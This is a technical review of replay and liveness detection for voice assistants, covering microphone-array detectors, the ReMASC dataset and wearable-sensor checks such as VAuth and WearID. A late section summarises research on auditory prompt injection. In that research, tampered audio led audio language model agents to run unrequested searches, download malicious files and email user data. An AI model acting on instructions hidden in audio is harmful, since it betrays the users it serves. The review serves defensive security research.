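For a ring with a radius of 5 cm, the formula gives 3.54 cm. Meng and colleagues simulated such a ring with six microphones and sources 1 to 3 metres away, and reported an average of 3.38 cm that varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre. The 3.38 may be a misprint, because neither the approximation nor a different definition of standard deviation explains the difference. The approximation is accurate to about a thousandth of a centimetre at these distances. Their maximum of 7.07 cm for two microphones implies that they divided by *N* − 1 instead of *N*, but that would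 give 3.87 cm for six. Their argument requires only that the spread be constant, which the formula supports.

The calculation assumes that the mouth is level with the microphones. If the source is higher, all the differences in distance are multiplied by the cosine of its elevation angle. For a mouth 60 cm above the microphones, the spread is about 3.0 cm at a horizontal distance of 1 metre and 3.4 cm at 2.4 metres. The normalisation in step 5 lessens the effect of this, because it removes any factor that affects all frequencies equally.

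### What the array fingerprint measures

A constant spread of distances helps only if distance affects live and replayed sound differently. In the theory behind ArrayID, absorption by air provides this effect. Meng and colleagues modelled the sound at microphone *k* as

*y*ₖ = *C* · e^(−*α*·*d*ₖ) · *s*

where *s* is the sound at the source, *C* a constant and *α* the absorption coefficient of air. Taking logarithms and then the standard deviation across channels leaves *α* · *σ*, up to a constant factor.

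Air absorbs a negligible amount of ultrasound over the width of a smart speaker, and even less of speech. At 5 kHz, the highest frequency ArrayID uses for the fingerprint, the same ISO formula gives a loss of about 0.004 dB across the 10 cm ring. Sound also weakens as it spreads out, and when the source is 60 cm away, this creates a difference of about 1.5 dB between the two sides of the ring, more than 300 times as much.

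A more basic difficulty is that, at a given frequency, air absorbs the same share of a sound whether it came from a mouth or a loudspeaker, and distance weakens both equally. If both sources were points, *α* · *σ* would be identical for a live command and its replay.

Meng and colleagues gave a better explanation in the same paper's discussion of attacks that imitate a live spectrum: neither human vocal organs nor loudspeakers are point sources, so the microphones receive noticeably different sounds. CaField uses the same directional effect. A follow-up, *Privacy-preserving Liveness Detection for Securing Smart Voice Interfaces* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2023), dropped the derivation from absorption and gave each source a separate gain towards each microphone.

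A source's directionality can produce measurable differences in level between microphones, but not in every position. Seen from a loudspeaker cone 10 cm wide and 2.4 metres away, a 10 cm array spans only about 2.4 degrees. At 5 kHz, the standard formula for a flat vibrating disc gives a difference across the array of about 0.01 dB if the cone points straight at it, and about 1 dB if the cone points 30 degrees away. Reflections probably add to this in a real room, because a directional source sends different sound towards each wall and the reflections combine differently at each microphone.

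ArrayID's fingerprint mixes directional information with the source's ordinary spectrum, which a single microphone can measure. This happens because the working system, unlike the theory, does not take logarithms before comparing channels. Suppose six microphones record strengths of 10, 11, 12, 12, 11 and 10 in one frequency band, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.8. If another source is twice as strong in this band alone, all six values and their standard deviation double, so the fingerprint changes even though the relative differences between the microphones are the same. The other two sets of features also contain spectral information.

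The room where the attacker made the recording may provide another clue. *On the role of room acoustics in audio presentation attack detection* points out that replayed speech carries the effects of two rooms, while live speech has passed through only one. Meng and colleagues recorded people from 0.6 to 2.4 metres away and then replayed the samples, so their attacks may contain more of the recording room's echo than attacks recorded close to the victim's mouth. Yang and colleagues recorded their attacks with a phone near the speaker's mouth, which gives a detector less of this echo to use.

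### ArrayID's results

Like the EarArray team, the researchers could not record the separate channels of commercial speakers, so they used two development boards with rings of six and eight microphones. Twenty people (18 men and two women, aged 18 to 32) spoke 20 commands, and 14 devices, including phones, tablets, a laptop and several loudspeakers, replayed them from the same positions. The final collection contains 32,780 samples, including 22,539 attacks.

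ArrayID classified 99.84 percent of the samples correctly. It accepted 13 attacks and rejected 40 genuine commands, a false rejection rate of 0.39 percent. At that rate, a household giving 30 commands a day would have one rejected every eight or nine days on average.

Meng and colleagues also ran their own versions of Void and CaField on these recordings. Void reached 98.81 percent accuracy, so a single channel was enough to classify most of the samples. ArrayID made about a seventh as many errors as Void. CaField, which uses two channels, reached 77.99 percent, a poor result given that labelling every sample an attack would score 69 percent.

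ArrayID remained accurate when people changed position. A classifier trained at one distance was more than 99.4 percent accurate at the other distances tested, which ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 metres. Accuracy was 99.3 percent in a different room and 98.2 percent when people walked while speaking or while carrying the playback device. With four, six and eight microphones it stayed between 99.78 and 99.90 percent, as expected if three evenly spaced microphones are enough to cancel the effect of angle. ArrayID also scored 97.78 percent on ReMASC, a set of recordings collected by another team.

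ArrayID was less accurate on people it had not been trained on. In the main test, the training and test data both included samples from the same 20 people. When Meng and colleagues instead trained ArrayID on 19 people and tested it on the twentieth, average accuracy fell to 92.97 percent, and for one person it was only 74.53 percent. If that person gave 30 commands a day, and live and replayed samples were equally likely to be misclassified, ArrayID would refuse seven or eight of those commands.

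One reason may be that the features contain a lot of information about the speaker's identity. The same features identified the speaker among the 20 participants with 99.88 percent accuracy. A network trained on these people can learn to recognise their live voices without learning what live voices have in common. When the training data included a person's genuine speech but no replays of it, ArrayID still caught 99.68 percent of the attacks using that person's voice. The problem is therefore manageable for residents who enrol, but guests usually haven't enrolled.

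Noise also lowered accuracy considerably. Meng and colleagues trained the classifier in a quiet room, at about 30 dB, and then played white noise near the array. Accuracy was 98.8 percent with 45 dB of noise and 86.3 percent with 65 dB, roughly the level of a conversation. Unlike white noise, a television's sound changes constantly, and it comes from a loudspeaker, so a live command might reach the array mixed with the kind of sound the detector is supposed to reject.

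The 2023 follow-up describes LiveArray, which uses nearly the same features but trains through federated learning, without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. Each home trains a copy of the network and sends only changes in its parameters to a server. Accuracy was 99.16 percent with the 20 participants divided into six groups, but fell to 90.71 percent when each participant formed a separate group, which is closer to the situation in small households. For people outside the training data, accuracy was 90.63 percent. LiveArray uses ArrayID's recordings, so these figures are not an independent replication.

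### Following the changes of a moving mouth

VoShield distinguishes a living speaker from a loudspeaker by tracking the ratio of power between pairs of microphones over time. A mouth opens and closes during speech, which changes how strongly it sends sound in each direction, while a loudspeaker's opening stays the same size.

For a fixed loudspeaker, the power at microphone *i* is roughly *G*ᵢ(*f*) · *S*(*f*, *t*), where *S* is the power of the speech and *G*ᵢ describes the loudspeaker's output in that direction and the path to the microphone. The ratio between two microphones is

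*R*(*f*, *t*) = *G*₁(*f*) / *G*₂(*f*)

The speech cancels out, and nothing on the right changes with time. A plot of this ratio, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, shows steady horizontal stripes. For a mouth, *G*₁ and *G*₂ change with time, so the stripes break up. Noise and pauses also disturb a loudspeaker's stripes, so VoShield uses a neural network to recognise the pattern.

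The cancellation removes the source's ordinary spectrum, which ArrayID partly keeps. It also lets VoShield work without a particular value of the ratio, so a person can stand somewhere new, provided the ratio fluctuates while they speak.

Yang and colleagues tested VoShield on a ring of four microphones, with 12 people, 30 commands and four loudspeakers. The system used the first second of each command and four pairs of microphones. A single pair would be unreliable, because from some directions the ratio hardly depends on the size of the mouth. The team kept 15 percent of about 13,000 samples for testing. VoShield classified 98.2 percent of the test samples correctly, with a false acceptance rate of 2.1 percent.

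| System | People and playback devices | Accuracy, people in the training data | Accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrayID | 20 and 14 | 99.84% | 92.97% |
| LiveArray | 20 and 14 (same recordings) | 99.16% | 90.63% |
| VoShield | 12 and 4 | 98.2% | 86.2% |

VoShield was tested on different recordings, so its figures in the table can't be compared directly with those of the other two systems. But all three systems were 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate for new people. The drop is somewhat surprising for VoShield, since the ratio removes the words and the volume. Yang and colleagues suggested that pauses, rhythm and the shape of the mouth still differ between people. Using their features, they could tell the 12 participants apart with 87.6 percent accuracy.

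VoShield's accuracy fell with distance, from 98.9 percent at half a metre to 92.9 percent at 3 metres and 89.1 percent at 4 metres. This is expected, because closely spaced microphones receive sound from nearly the same direction when the source is far away. Accuracy was 91.5 percent when the person or loudspeaker faced away from the array.

ArrayID showed no comparable decline up to 2.4 metres, perhaps because its spectral features depend less on small differences in angle. Yang and colleagues objected that an attacker can manipulate these features and that ArrayID depends on a ring with many microphones. Meng and colleagues' result with four microphones partly answers the second objection, but many phones and laptops have no ring.

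### Attacks designed to look live

In a modulated replay attack, the attacker tries to compensate in advance for how the loudspeaker changes a recording. The attacker measures the gain *g*₁(*f*) from the loudspeaker to the target microphone at each frequency *f*, then applies the inverse filter 1/*g*₁(*f*) to the recording. The microphone then receives the original recording *v*(*f*) almost unchanged, which defeats a detector that relies on one channel's spectrum.

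At another microphone *k*, the result is

*y*ₖ(*f*) = *v*(*f*) · *g*ₖ(*f*) / *g*₁(*f*)

One filter can correct only one channel. The ratio between the two microphone channels still depends on the loudspeaker's directional pattern and the sound's path to each microphone, so it can reveal the attack.

Meng and colleagues tried the attack with three devices and 10 people. ArrayID caught every sample from an Amazon Echo, 97.29 percent from a Xiaomi phone and 92.74 percent from an iPad. It had caught every sample from the same model of iPad in an earlier test with ordinary replays, so compensating for the spectrum helped the attacker. This is consistent with ArrayID relying partly on the ordinary spectrum. Most of the attacks still failed, so the differences between channels must also contribute to detection. An attacker with several loudspeakers might control several channels at once, but would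 have to know the room and the array's position quite precisely.

ArrayID also caught all 100 attempts with each of two kinds of adversarial audio, which were played through loudspeakers like any other replay. The audio was not optimised to deceive ArrayID. An attacker who can query a detector repeatedly could search for changes to the audio that lower the detector's suspicion score as well as changes that produce the desired command.

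An attacker can also play sound from a loudspeaker while a person is talking. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial audio that alters a user's command as they speak it, and reports that it bypassed three liveness detection mechanisms more than 95 percent of the time. Ahmed and colleagues had reported that Void caught 98.2 percent of attacks that combined replayed and live voices, so success in detecting one such mixture doesn't reliably predict success with another.

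### Wanted commands from a loudspeaker

Meng and colleagues count every command from a loudspeaker as an attack. This works for measuring accuracy, but some people can speak only through a loudspeaker. A person with a severe speech impairment may type a sentence or select it with eye movements, and a speech synthesiser then says it aloud. A voice assistant can be especially useful to someone who also has trouble reaching a light switch or telephone.

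A perfect liveness detector would refuse all of this person's commands. The false rejection rates above exclude these refusals because they count as successes in the tests. Better microphones or more training data from people who speak with their mouths would not help.

The household could add recordings of the synthesiser to the genuine training examples. The detector might then accept that loudspeaker, but it would probably also accept an attacker who took control of it or used a similar model. A safer option is for the synthesiser to send its text to the assistant over an authenticated connection. The assistant would then not need to check the sound, but the manufacturers of both devices would have to support the connection.

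Relayed commands raise a similar problem. A parent who is away from home might call a teenager's phone and ask the assistant, over the phone's loudspeaker, to turn off the oven. An attacker who has taken over the phone could play the same sentence from the same place. The array would receive practically the same sound in both cases, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as a confirmation in the parent's own account.

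By contrast, the burglar in the hallway passes the check because the voice is live. Speaker recognition may stop a stranger, but a skilled mimic could get past it, and Yan and colleagues left human mimics out of their threat model. An intruder could also play a recording of the owner to pass speaker recognition, while shaking the loudspeaker by hand to imitate the changing sound of a mouth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that VoShield cannot defend against this. They consider it outside their scope because the attacker has to be in the home, where the user would easily notice the movement, though this may hold only when the user is present.

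These mistakes would do less harm if the check were stricter for some commands than for others. Yang and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for financial commands, though genuine users would have to repeat themselves more often. An assistant could also skip the liveness check for lights and music and apply it to purchases and door locks. A person who speaks through a speech synthesiser could then turn on the lamp, but would need another way to unlock the door.

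## How array detectors fare across many attacks and in unfamiliar rooms

Most of the scores in the previous section come from recordings each team made itself, so a higher score may only reflect easier recordings. ReMASC, a public collection of genuine and replayed voice commands, allows a fairer comparison, and detectors make far more mistakes on it. The best have equal error rates of roughly 5 to 16 percent in environments included in their training data, and around 20 percent in new ones.

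### Four arrays in four environments

In *ReMASC*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2019) recorded fifty people aged 18 to 36 speaking commands from a list of 132, including 31 they considered security-sensitive. Four development kits on one stand recorded each command at the same time. Two kits had their microphones in a line, one with two microphones and the other with four. The third had a ring of six, and the fourth had a ring of six plus one in the centre.

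The participants also held two recorders close to their mouths. As in the VoShield tests, recordings made this close contain little echo from the original room for a detector to use. The team later played them to the arrays through two loudspeakers, a pair of headphones and an iPod, and in the car also through the built-in audio system. They added synthetic speech in 26 voices.

The four environments are quite different:

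- a student plaza with chatter, traffic and wind, where people spoke from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away
- a quiet study room, with 18 combinations of device position and speaking position
- a lounge where televisions and music players were running
- a minivan travelling at 3 to 40 miles per hour, with the arrays on the centre console

The lounge tests a problem that ArrayID's white-noise experiment left open: a live command mixed with sound from loudspeakers.

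ReMASC contains 9,240 genuine and 45,472 replayed samples. Each array's recording counts as a separate sample, so there are only about a quarter as many distinct commands and replays. The collection has a core set for training and an evaluation set for testing, with no speakers in common.

Gong and colleagues first trained a standard single-channel detector on an older collection of close-range indoor recordings. Its equal error rate was 23.9 percent on that collection and 39.6 to 49 percent in the four ReMASC environments; guessing would give 50 percent.

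In *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, Neri and Virtanen (2026) call ReMASC the only public collection of real multi-channel recordings for this task, although Meng and colleagues had promised to share theirs. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) uses ReMASC to test whether training on simulated rooms works for real ones, and *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection* (2025) uses it to study detectors used with an unfamiliar array. Most of what researchers know about array detectors outside their own laboratories therefore depends on recordings of 50 people and a few playback devices from 2019.

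### Merging the channels or keeping them apart

When beamforming merges the channels for speech recognition, it may remove noise and high frequencies that would give a loudspeaker away. Gong, Yang and Poellabauer (2020), in *Detecting Replay Attacks Using Multi-Channel Audio*, kept the merging but changed its purpose. Their neural network learns how to combine the channels and how to recognise replays at the same time, so the training favours whatever combination reveals an attack. Each combination has the form

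*y* = *h*₁ ∗ *x*₁ + *h*₂ ∗ *x*₂ + … + *h*_C ∗ *x*_C

where *x*₁ to *x*_C are the channels, *h*₁ to *h*_C are learned filters, and ∗ means that a filter is applied to a channel. The main version computes 64 such sums, each with its own filters, and passes them to the rest of the network.

Using all the channels instead of one lowered the equal error rate on every array, and the average fell from 22.9 percent to 16.7 percent. Gong and colleagues tested whether this improvement came from the extra filters in a network with more inputs. They filled all the inputs with copies of the first channel, and the error rates stayed close to those for a single channel, so the improvement came from the differences between microphones.

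The detector in *Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems with Microphone Array* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) converts each channel separately into two spectrograms. One contains the magnitude of the sound at each frequency and moment, and the other contains its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. A neural network receives both spectrograms from every channel.

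Magnitude measures how loud a sound is at each microphone, while phase contains information about when it arrived. If a 1 kHz tone reaches one microphone a tenth of a millisecond after another, the two phases differ by a tenth of a cycle. Adding the channels together can erase differences between microphones. For example, strengths of 8 and 2 at two microphones have the same sum as strengths of 5 and 5.

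On ReMASC replays, Li, Shi and colleagues reported equal error rates of 6.6 to 15.7 percent, depending on the array, compared with 14.9 to 19.8 percent for the 2020 network. Their detector's error rate fell from 17.1 to 11 percent as the number of microphone channels rose from one to four.

Extra channels helped both designs about equally. The newer detector's error rate fell from 17.1 to 11 percent, a reduction of about 36 percent. On the four-microphone array, the 2020 network's error rate fell from 23.7 to 15.4 percent as it gained the same number of channels, a reduction of 35 percent. Much of the newer detector's advantage was also already there with one channel. These figures therefore don't show that keeping the channels separate caused the improvement.

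A later detector merges the channels and does at least as well. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer*, describe M-ALRAD, which computes

*X*(*t*, *f*) = *w*₁(*t*, *f*) · *X*₁(*t*, *f*) + … + *w*_N(*t*, *f*) · *X*_N(*t*, *f*)

Here *X*₁ to *X*_N are the spectrograms of the channels, including phase, and the weights *w* can differ for every moment *t* and frequency *f*. A small network computes the weights from all the channels. The weights can therefore depend on differences between microphones that would be lost in the sum, and may preserve some of that information. With weights fixed across all recordings, M-ALRAD did about as well on the two smaller arrays but worse on the two larger ones, by 6 percentage points on the ring of six microphones.

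The table gives equal error rates for three detectors on the four ReMASC arrays. The single-channel version of M-ALRAD receives copies of one channel.

| Detector | 2 microphones, line | 4 microphones, line | 6 microphones, ring | 7 microphones, ring and centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network, one channel | 16.6% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 27.5% |
| 2020 network, all channels | 14.9% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 19.8% |
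| M-ALRAD, one channel | 5.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| M-ALRAD, all channels | 5.2% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Acoustic maps, all channels | 21.6% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 19.7% |

Larger arrays seem to do worse in the first four rows, as Neri and Virtanen remark, but the number of microphones can't be the cause, because the same pattern appears when the detectors use only one channel from each device. The devices differ in other ways, including sampling rate. The one with seven microphones samples sound 16,000 times a second, which leaves out everything above 8 kHz, while the others sample 44,100 times a second. When Gong and colleagues added microphones one at a time within each device, errors generally fell, with little further gain after the second or third microphone on the two larger arrays.

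The low scores for the two-microphone kit may also be misleading. A hardware fault destroyed its genuine recordings from the study room. If its replays from that room survived, a network could learn to label any recording with the study room's echo as an attack.

Both the 2020 network and M-ALRAD examine only the first second of a recording, which Gong and colleagues found worked better than half a second or one and a half seconds. An attacker who controls a television in the room could exploit this by waiting for the user to say the wake word and then playing a command through the television, so that much of the first second contains a live voice. Neither study tested this attack.

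### One detector for several attacks

Li, Shi and colleagues wanted a single detector for sound that comes from a machine, whether it is a replay, synthetic speech, a command disguised as noise, ultrasonic injection or adversarial audio. When they added five more attack types to the ReMASC replays, the detector's average equal error rate was 12.9 percent.

Comparing a combined detector's error rate of 12.9 percent with EarArray's accuracy of about 99 percent overstates the combined detector's disadvantage, because EarArray accepts ordinary replays. An assistant that uses EarArray would need other detectors too, and each one would refuse some genuine commands. If five specialised detectors each refused 2 percent of genuine commands, and their mistakes were independent, together they would refuse 9.6 percent, which is still lower than 12.9 percent.

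An average error rate also doesn't show how errors vary between types of attack. An attacker can choose the type that most often gets through, so the highest false acceptance rate matters more for security than the average.

### Environments missing from the training data

Reflections differ from one microphone to the next, so a network that learns from the differences between channels can also learn to recognise the room. This may help during training, for example if one room has more replays than another, but it is useless or harmful in a new home.

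Li, Shi and colleagues used a training method called unsupervised domain adaptation to discourage this. In a common form of the method, the network has two outputs. One decides whether the sound came from a person or a machine, and the other tries to name the environment. The layers that both outputs share learn to minimise

loss(source) − *λ* · loss(environment)

Because of the minus sign, training pushes these layers to make the environment hard to identify, and *λ* sets how strongly. The remaining features should reveal a loudspeaker in any room.

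The adaptation lowered the average equal error rate in a new environment from 30.3 to 21.8 percent, a reduction of more than a quarter. This was still well above the 6.6 to 15.7 percent for familiar environments. The moving car was among the hardest environments.

Domain adaptation usually also needs recordings from the new environment, although nobody has to label them as genuine or fake. A smart speaker could collect these in its first days in a home, but it would be less well protected during that time, and the household would have to let it store some of their speech.

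Other detectors also do worse in new environments. For each environment, the table below gives the equal error rate first with that environment in the training data, then without it.

| Detector | Plaza | Study room | Lounge | Moving car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-channel baseline (2019) | 13.5% / 19.9% | 17.4% / 39.9% | 21.3% / 34.6% | 22.1% / 48.9% | 18.6% / 35.8% |
| M-ALRAD (2025) | 8.1% / 13.8% | 5.8% / 20.3% | 7.5% / 15.1% | 14.0% / 24.2% | 8.9% / 18.4% |
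| Acoustic maps (2026) | 13.9% / 27.1% | 19.2% / 41.6% | 11.9% / 28.3% | 21.7% / 43.2% | 16.7% / 35.1% |

M-ALRAD has the lowest error rates in new environments, but even its average error rate roughly doubles there. To help it handle unfamiliar rooms, its designers penalised large weights and similar weighting patterns across microphones during training. Its 18.4 percent error rate is slightly lower than the 21.8 percent that Li, Shi and colleagues reported. This difference is too small to show which approach is better, because the networks and training procedures also differ.

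Neri and Virtanen use software to point the array in 3,731 directions in turn and measure how much sound arrives from each one in several frequency bands. A small neural network then classifies the resulting acoustic map.

In a familiar environment, the maps worked about as well as the best competing detector on the ring of six microphones. In new environments, their average error rate was almost the same as that of the 2019 single-channel baseline. The maps contain reflections as well as direct sound from the source, and reflections depend on the room. A detector may therefore not be able to use spatial information in a new room, even though that information may be hard for an attacker to fake.

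Almost all the participants recorded in only one environment, so leaving that environment out of training also removes their voices. This probably accounts for little of the increase in errors, since the tests in familiar environments also used new voices. The car also had its own list of 49 commands, and its built-in loudspeakers appear nowhere else in ReMASC. A detector that fails there may have trouble with the engine noise, the small cabin or the unfamiliar playback system, and the error rates don't separate these causes.

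### Why ArrayID scored so much higher

Meng and colleagues reported 97.78 percent accuracy for ArrayID on ReMASC, using only the two arrays with microphones in a ring. Li, Shi and colleagues reported accuracies of 93.5 and 85.4 percent on those arrays, an average of about 89 percent. The gap of roughly 8 percentage points is probably due more to how the two teams divided the recordings than to their detectors.

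Li, Shi and colleagues trained on ReMASC's core set and tested on its evaluation set, which contains different people. Meng and colleagues don't state how they divided ReMASC, but they used 12,023 recordings, exactly the total that Li, Shi and colleagues list for training on the same two arrays (5,862 and 6,161). ArrayID's training and test recordings therefore both appear to come from the core set, the part of ReMASC meant for training.

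Meng and colleagues trained ArrayID on half of their own recordings and tested it on the other half, with the same people in both. They may have split ReMASC the same way, in which case the test voices were also in the training data. On their own recordings, ArrayID's accuracy was 6.9 percentage points lower for people it had not been trained on. Subtracting that from its 97.78 percent accuracy on ReMASC gives 90.9 percent, close to the average that Li, Shi and colleagues reported.

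This calculation is rough, because the drop measured on one collection may differ on another. But it shows that different divisions of the data could explain most of the gap. Training ArrayID on the core set and testing it on the evaluation set would show whether they do.

A random split puts the same rooms, playback devices and often recording sessions in both the training and test halves, along with the same voices. In ReMASC, the test half may also contain near copies of training samples. The arrays recorded each command simultaneously, so the six-microphone version could end up in training and the seven-microphone version in the test. The team also played many of the close recordings more than once, with different equipment or from different positions. A detector could do well on these by remembering a particular utterance, which wouldn't help it detect a new attack.

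The comparison within Meng and colleagues' study is more informative, because Void presumably had the same advantage as ArrayID of familiar speakers and rooms. On the same ReMASC recordings, Void reached 84.37 percent accuracy and CaField reached 82.44 percent, while ArrayID made about a seventh as many errors as Void. ArrayID may have gained more from the familiar speakers and rooms, since its features identify people so well, but the comparison is still evidence that a full array helps.

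Accuracy can also be misleading on ReMASC. Replays make up about 87 percent of the evaluation set, so a program that labeled every recording an attack would be about 87 percent accurate. If the share is similar for each array, that program would score higher than the detector that reached 85.4 percent. The equal error rate avoids this problem.

### Twenty commands a day

If a household gives its assistant 20 genuine commands a day, ArrayID's false rejection rate of 0.39 percent on its designers' own recordings would mean one refused command in about 13 days, which most people would hardly notice. At 6.6 percent, the best result Li, Shi and colleagues reported for a single array, the assistant would refuse 1.3 commands a day. At 21.8 percent, their average for a new environment, it would refuse 4.4 a day, and many users would probably turn the check off.

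ArrayID's results for new people suggest that the refusals would also fall unevenly across the household. An average of one or two refusals a day could mean that the assistant nearly always works for one person but often fails for another. Repeating the command may not help the second person, because their voice will still be unfamiliar to the detector.

False alarms are an even bigger problem because real attacks are rare. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, this household would face one about every 500 days. In that time, a detector that misjudges 6.6 percent of attacks and 6.6 percent of genuine commands would refuse about 660 genuine commands and have a 93.4 percent chance of stopping the attack, which works out to about 700 false alarms for every attack stopped.

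With so many false alarms, users would soon ignore a message such as "possible attack detected". The assistant would do better to use the score in the background, for instance to decide when to ask for confirmation on a phone before it unlocks a door.

An attacker may also get several tries. If 6.6 percent of replays get through and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have about a 50 percent chance of at least one success. At 15.7 percent, the highest rate Li, Shi and colleagues reported for any of the four arrays, four attempts give about the same chance. Real attempts would not be independent, since the same recording from the same loudspeaker would tend to get similar scores, but the attacker could change the volume, the recording or the loudspeaker's position. A temporary lock after several refusals would limit the number of tries, though at these error rates it would sometimes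 lock out the household too.

### Attacks on audio language models

The detectors discussed so far were tested on replays, synthetic voices, ultrasound and adversarial audio aimed mostly at older speech recognition systems. None was tested on the newer attacks on audio language models. These models can use tools such as web search or email, so a successful attack can do more than produce a wrong transcript.

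In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on 13 models. The attacker tampers with a recording that someone else gives to the assistant, without knowing what that person will ask. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent across six kinds of misbehaviour. Commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft carried out actions their users had not requested, including sensitive web searches, downloads of malicious files and emails containing user information. Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to both companies.

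In these scenarios, the tampered sound arrives as digital data instead of through a microphone array. A user uploads a recording or refers to an online video, a participant in an online meeting sends altered audio, or an agent fetches a file from a web page or message. An array detector therefore has no separate microphone channels to compare.

Chen and colleagues contrast their attack with earlier ones, called jailbreaks, that try to make an audio language model give harmful answers. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user and controls the whole input. An array check would do little to stop an attacker who can speak to the assistant in person or send it a file.

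An array could help detect tampered audio if the audio still worked after a loudspeaker played it in the room, because the detector would have a physical source to examine, as with any other replay. But people also ask assistants to listen to loudspeakers, for example to identify a song or translate a video, and refusing all loudspeaker sound would disable these features. The assistant would instead have to accept the live request as an instruction and treat the song or video only as material. A liveness detector could help label the two sources, but it can't stop the language model from following an instruction hidden in the material.

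## Checking with a second sensor that a person spoke

The array detectors in the last two sections use only sound, and they make many more mistakes with unfamiliar voices and rooms. A second sensor can measure the person directly. Researchers have used such sensors to check whether the user's body vibrated with the speech the assistant heard, whether somebody's mouth moved as the words arrived, or whether the voice came from where the user is. A hacked television behind the sofa might pass the location check, but it can't make the user's throat vibrate.

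### Speech felt through the skin

When people speak, their vocal folds open and close between about 80 and 333 times a second, and the vibration spreads to the skin of the face, throat and chest. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) presents VAuth, which detects this vibration with an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in motion. The accelerometer sits in glasses, an earbud or a necklace and has to touch the skin.

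VAuth sends the vibration and the microphone recording to a server. The server filters out slow movements such as walking, converts both signals to 8,000 samples a second and shifts one until they line up. It then deletes every part of the microphone recording made while the skin was not vibrating. If the user is silent, this removes a command played through a loudspeaker almost entirely, and it should do the same for commands that arrive as ultrasound or laser light.

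The remaining pieces go through further tests. VAuth drops any piece that is shorter than 20 milliseconds, lacks the regular pulses of the vocal folds, or has pulses that differ in timing by more than 25 percent between the two signals. It also calculates

correlation = max over *s* of | Σ *a*(*t*) · *m*(*t* + *s*) | / √( Σ *a*² · Σ *m*² )

where *a* is the vibration, *m* the microphone signal and *s* a shift in time. A value of 1 means that the two have the same shape, and VAuth drops pieces with values below 0.25. A support vector machine then judges the surviving pieces together, and the assistant receives only these.

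The team trained this classifier once, on 44 English speech sounds from one of the researchers. Users don't have to enrol, because VAuth compares two recordings made at the same time and needs no stored example of the user's voice. VAuth therefore avoids the trouble array detectors have with new people.

Eighteen people tested VAuth with 30 commands each, wearing the accelerometer in all three positions, first standing still and then jogging. It accepted more than 97 percent of their commands on average. VAuth refused more commands from two people when they wore the necklace, because they spoke quietly. It accepted more of their commands when they jogged, because they raised their voices. VAuth also worked in Arabic, Chinese and Persian, and in Korean except when the speaker wore the glasses.

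Feng and colleagues calculated VAuth's false acceptance rate of 0.09 percent by pairing recordings on a computer. They compared the vibration from one command with microphone recordings of the same person's other commands. This is good evidence that VAuth can distinguish two sentences, but weaker evidence about replay attacks, because nobody played a recording to the assistant while the user was talking.

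The team also argued that longer commands are safer. For a command of *n* speech sounds that doesn't match the vibration, they derived the limit

false acceptance rate ≤ e^(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²)

where *θ* is the threshold for a match and *μ* the average score of mismatched sounds. Suppose *θ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.1. The limit is then about 0.01 percent for 50 sounds but 17 percent for ten, roughly the length of "unlock the door". The true rate may be far below the limit, but the guarantee is weak for short commands, which include some of the riskiest. The derivation also treats the scores of successive sounds as independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one voice.

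Two other tests came closer to real attacks. In one, the researchers aimed white noise at the accelerometer to see whether loud sound could shake it through the air. Noise at 90 dB registered only within 30 cm, and quieter noise only within 5 cm. In the other, they rebuilt the participants' commands from the acoustic features that speech recognisers use, which is how some attackers make commands that people can't understand. In about 99 percent of 3,240 comparisons, the rebuilt command did not match the vibration from the original. This test favoured the attacker, since a real user would rarely be saying the same command during an attack.

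### A watch that samples too slowly

VAuth needs an accelerometer that can pick up speech frequencies up to at least 4 kHz. Ordinary smartwatches have motion sensors, but their software limits them to 100 or 200 readings a second to save power. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) tried to use these sensors despite that limit in *WearID*.

At 200 readings a second, a sensor can represent frequencies only up to 100 Hz, which barely includes the pitch of a deep voice. Higher frequencies still leave a trace. A microphone filters out the frequencies it can't represent, but the watch's motion sensor has no such filter and records them as lower ones. This effect is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. A tone at frequency *f* appears at

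*f*_alias = | *f* − *N* · *f*_s |

where *f*_s is the sampling rate and *N* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A tone at 730 Hz therefore appears at |730 − 4 · 200| = 70 Hz. So do tones at 870, 930 and 1,070 Hz. The watches responded to sound between about 700 and 3,300 Hz, so at 200 readings a second 26 different frequencies end up at each point in the recording, and no software can separate them afterwards.

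WearID therefore degrades the microphone recording to match the watch. It takes the microphone's spectrogram, keeps the parts between 700 and 3,300 Hz that are louder than 70 dB, moves each to its aliased frequency and adds together those that overlap. The result approximates what the watch should have recorded if it picked up the same speech. Because the devices don't start recording at exactly the same time, WearID then shifts one spectrogram against the other by up to half a second and accepts the command if the best correlation is high enough.

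In WearID, sound reaches the watch through the air, whereas VAuth measures vibration in the user's body. The participants held the watch near their mouths. When the researchers played a recorded word from a loudspeaker, the watch responded at close range and hardly at all beyond 25 cm. WearID therefore tests whether the watch was close to the source of the sound, and a loudspeaker right next to the watch could pass. The loudspeaker and the watch stood on separate surfaces in this test. Earlier research on phones found that motion sensors pick up a loudspeaker through a shared hard surface, so WearID might be easier to attack when the user's wrist rests on the same table as a loudspeaker.

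Ten people in an office spoke 20 commands to a Google Home one metre away, using two watches and two ways of holding them. WearID accepted 99.6 to 99.8 percent of their commands. It had no false acceptances, but this was tested by matching commands against a watch that nobody was wearing, which recorded only background noise.

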